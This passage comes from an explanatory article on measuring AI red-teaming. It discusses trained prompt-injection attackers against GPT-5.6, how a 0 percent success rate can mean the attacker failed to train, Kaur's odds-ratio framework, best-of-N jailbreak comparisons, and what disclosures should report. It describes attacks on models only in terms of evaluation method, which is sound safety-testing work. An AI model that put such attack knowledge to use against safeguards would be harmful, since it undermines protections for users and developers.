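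These are good results, but the adaptive attacker's attacks had helped to train GPT-5.6, and the contestants had written theirs for earlier models. The results don't measure how well GPT-5.6 resists an unrelated attacker that trains against the finished model.

### When a low rate means failed training

A low success rate can mean that the target is robust or that the attacker never learned to attack it because all its early attempts failed.

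In September 2026, Yin and colleagues reported that attackers they trained against a GPT-5.6 model with two established methods, RL-Hammer and PISmith, had a success rate of 0 percent. An attacker trained with a different method succeeded on 69.6 percent of single attempts against the same model and broke 93.8 percent of test cases within ten attempts.

PISmith came from largely the same team and started from the same small model as the successful attacker, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain its zero success rate. The target had weaknesses that the two established methods failed to find. These figures show how much a near-zero success rate can depend on the attacker, though they don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because the teams used different tests and reasoning settings.

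The benchmark has 560 test cases, and the attacker failed all ten attempts at each, for a total of 5,600 failures. If the attempts were independent, we could say with 95 percent confidence that the success rate is below about 0.05 percent. That may be accurate for this attacker, but it is a very poor estimate of how easily someone else could break the target.

Kaur's framework gives a way to tell whether a failed campaign is informative. Let $q_1$ be the chance that the campaign breaks an unsafe target, and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks an acceptably safe one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the target is unsafe by

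$$\Lambda=\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, one failed campaign cuts the odds by a factor of nine. If $q_0$ is 0.85, it cuts them by a factor of only 1.5, even though the attacker is just as good at breaking unsafe targets. An attacker that never gets a training signal breaks neither kind of target, so $q_1$ and $q_0$ are both zero, $\Lambda$ is 1, and the tester learns nothing from the failure.

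Estimating $q_1$ requires a positive control, a target with a known weakness, that is also hard enough to attack. PISmith had earlier succeeded on 95 percent of single attempts against a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, on another benchmark. A tester who used GPT-5-nano as the control would have concluded that the method worked, then misread its zero successes against GPT-5.6.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even with an attack method that works. Kaur calculates that finding no failures in 520 independent tests lowers the odds of a true failure rate of 1 percent, relative to 0.5 percent, by a factor of about 14. The same result lowers the odds of 0.1 percent relative to 0.05 percent by a factor of only 1.3, so it hardly helps to tell those two rates apart.

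### What a report should disclose

The share of mixed groups during training, which Tava reported, is a simple check on whether the attacker had anything to learn from. If it stays near zero, a low success rate is mostly evidence that training failed. A graded reward needs a different check, such as how often rewards within a group differ.

Results for each seed show whether success depended on a lucky run. A report should also give the share of requests broken by at least one run, because different runs can find different weaknesses. Two runs that each break 50 percent of requests have the same average whether they break the same half or, between them, every request.

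The effective number of templates measures how concentrated the attacks were, and success rates by strategy show which weaknesses would remain after a fix. In the example with templates A and B, a breakdown by strategy would have shown the 60 percent weakness both before and after the developer blocked A. Rare strategies need extra tests because three successes in five attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 15 to 95 percent.

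People can find weaknesses that automated attackers miss. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants together broke all of them, while the automated search broke 69 percent. GPT-Red, however, found working attacks in far more scenarios than human red teamers did. The earlier contest pooled the efforts of hundreds of people, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI acknowledges that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

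A report should also compare the attacker with an untrained model that has the same tools. OpenAI did this by running GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 three times each on ten held-out data-theft tasks. The two models made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones, where GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The comparison shows what training added much better than GPT-Red's success rate alone.

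The easiest comparison is to repeat the original request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request 50 times to a Llama 2 model at a high temperature, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, though with a different judge. A fair comparison also needs the same number of attempts for each method. Another study claimed that its method beat a rival by 89 to 31 percent, but it had drawn 392 replies per request for its own method and one for the rival.

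Developers seldom publish enough for others to make these checks. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures found only one measure reported with exact counts of both harmful results and tests, and none reported with information about how attempts were correlated. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, reported harmful output on four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five replies to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful.

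Kaur also looked at the work of two evaluation bodies, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and at Anthropic's safety policy. All three did more to test whether safety extends beyond familiar attacks than to ensure adequate sample sizes or realistic test conditions. OpenAI's GPT-Red paper is unusually detailed about held-out tests, but its claim that GPT-Red's repeated attempts are highly diverse is based on "qualitative inspection".

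### When one attack is enough

Some evaluations need only one reliable attack. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence cannot count as robust if it fails against any adaptive attack. If a developer claims that nobody can make an agent leak private data, one reproducible leak refutes the claim, and finding ten more adds little. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise exempt red teaming used as an "existence proof" from their criticism of success rates.

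For this purpose, a narrow attacker may even work better, because training only for success can produce a more reliable attack than training for both success and variety. The tester still has to confirm that the attack worked, as Nasr and colleagues did by checking their successes by hand.

Failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists. Once the developer has blocked the attack that the tester found, the tester needs to retrain the attacker or use a different one to check whether another attack works.
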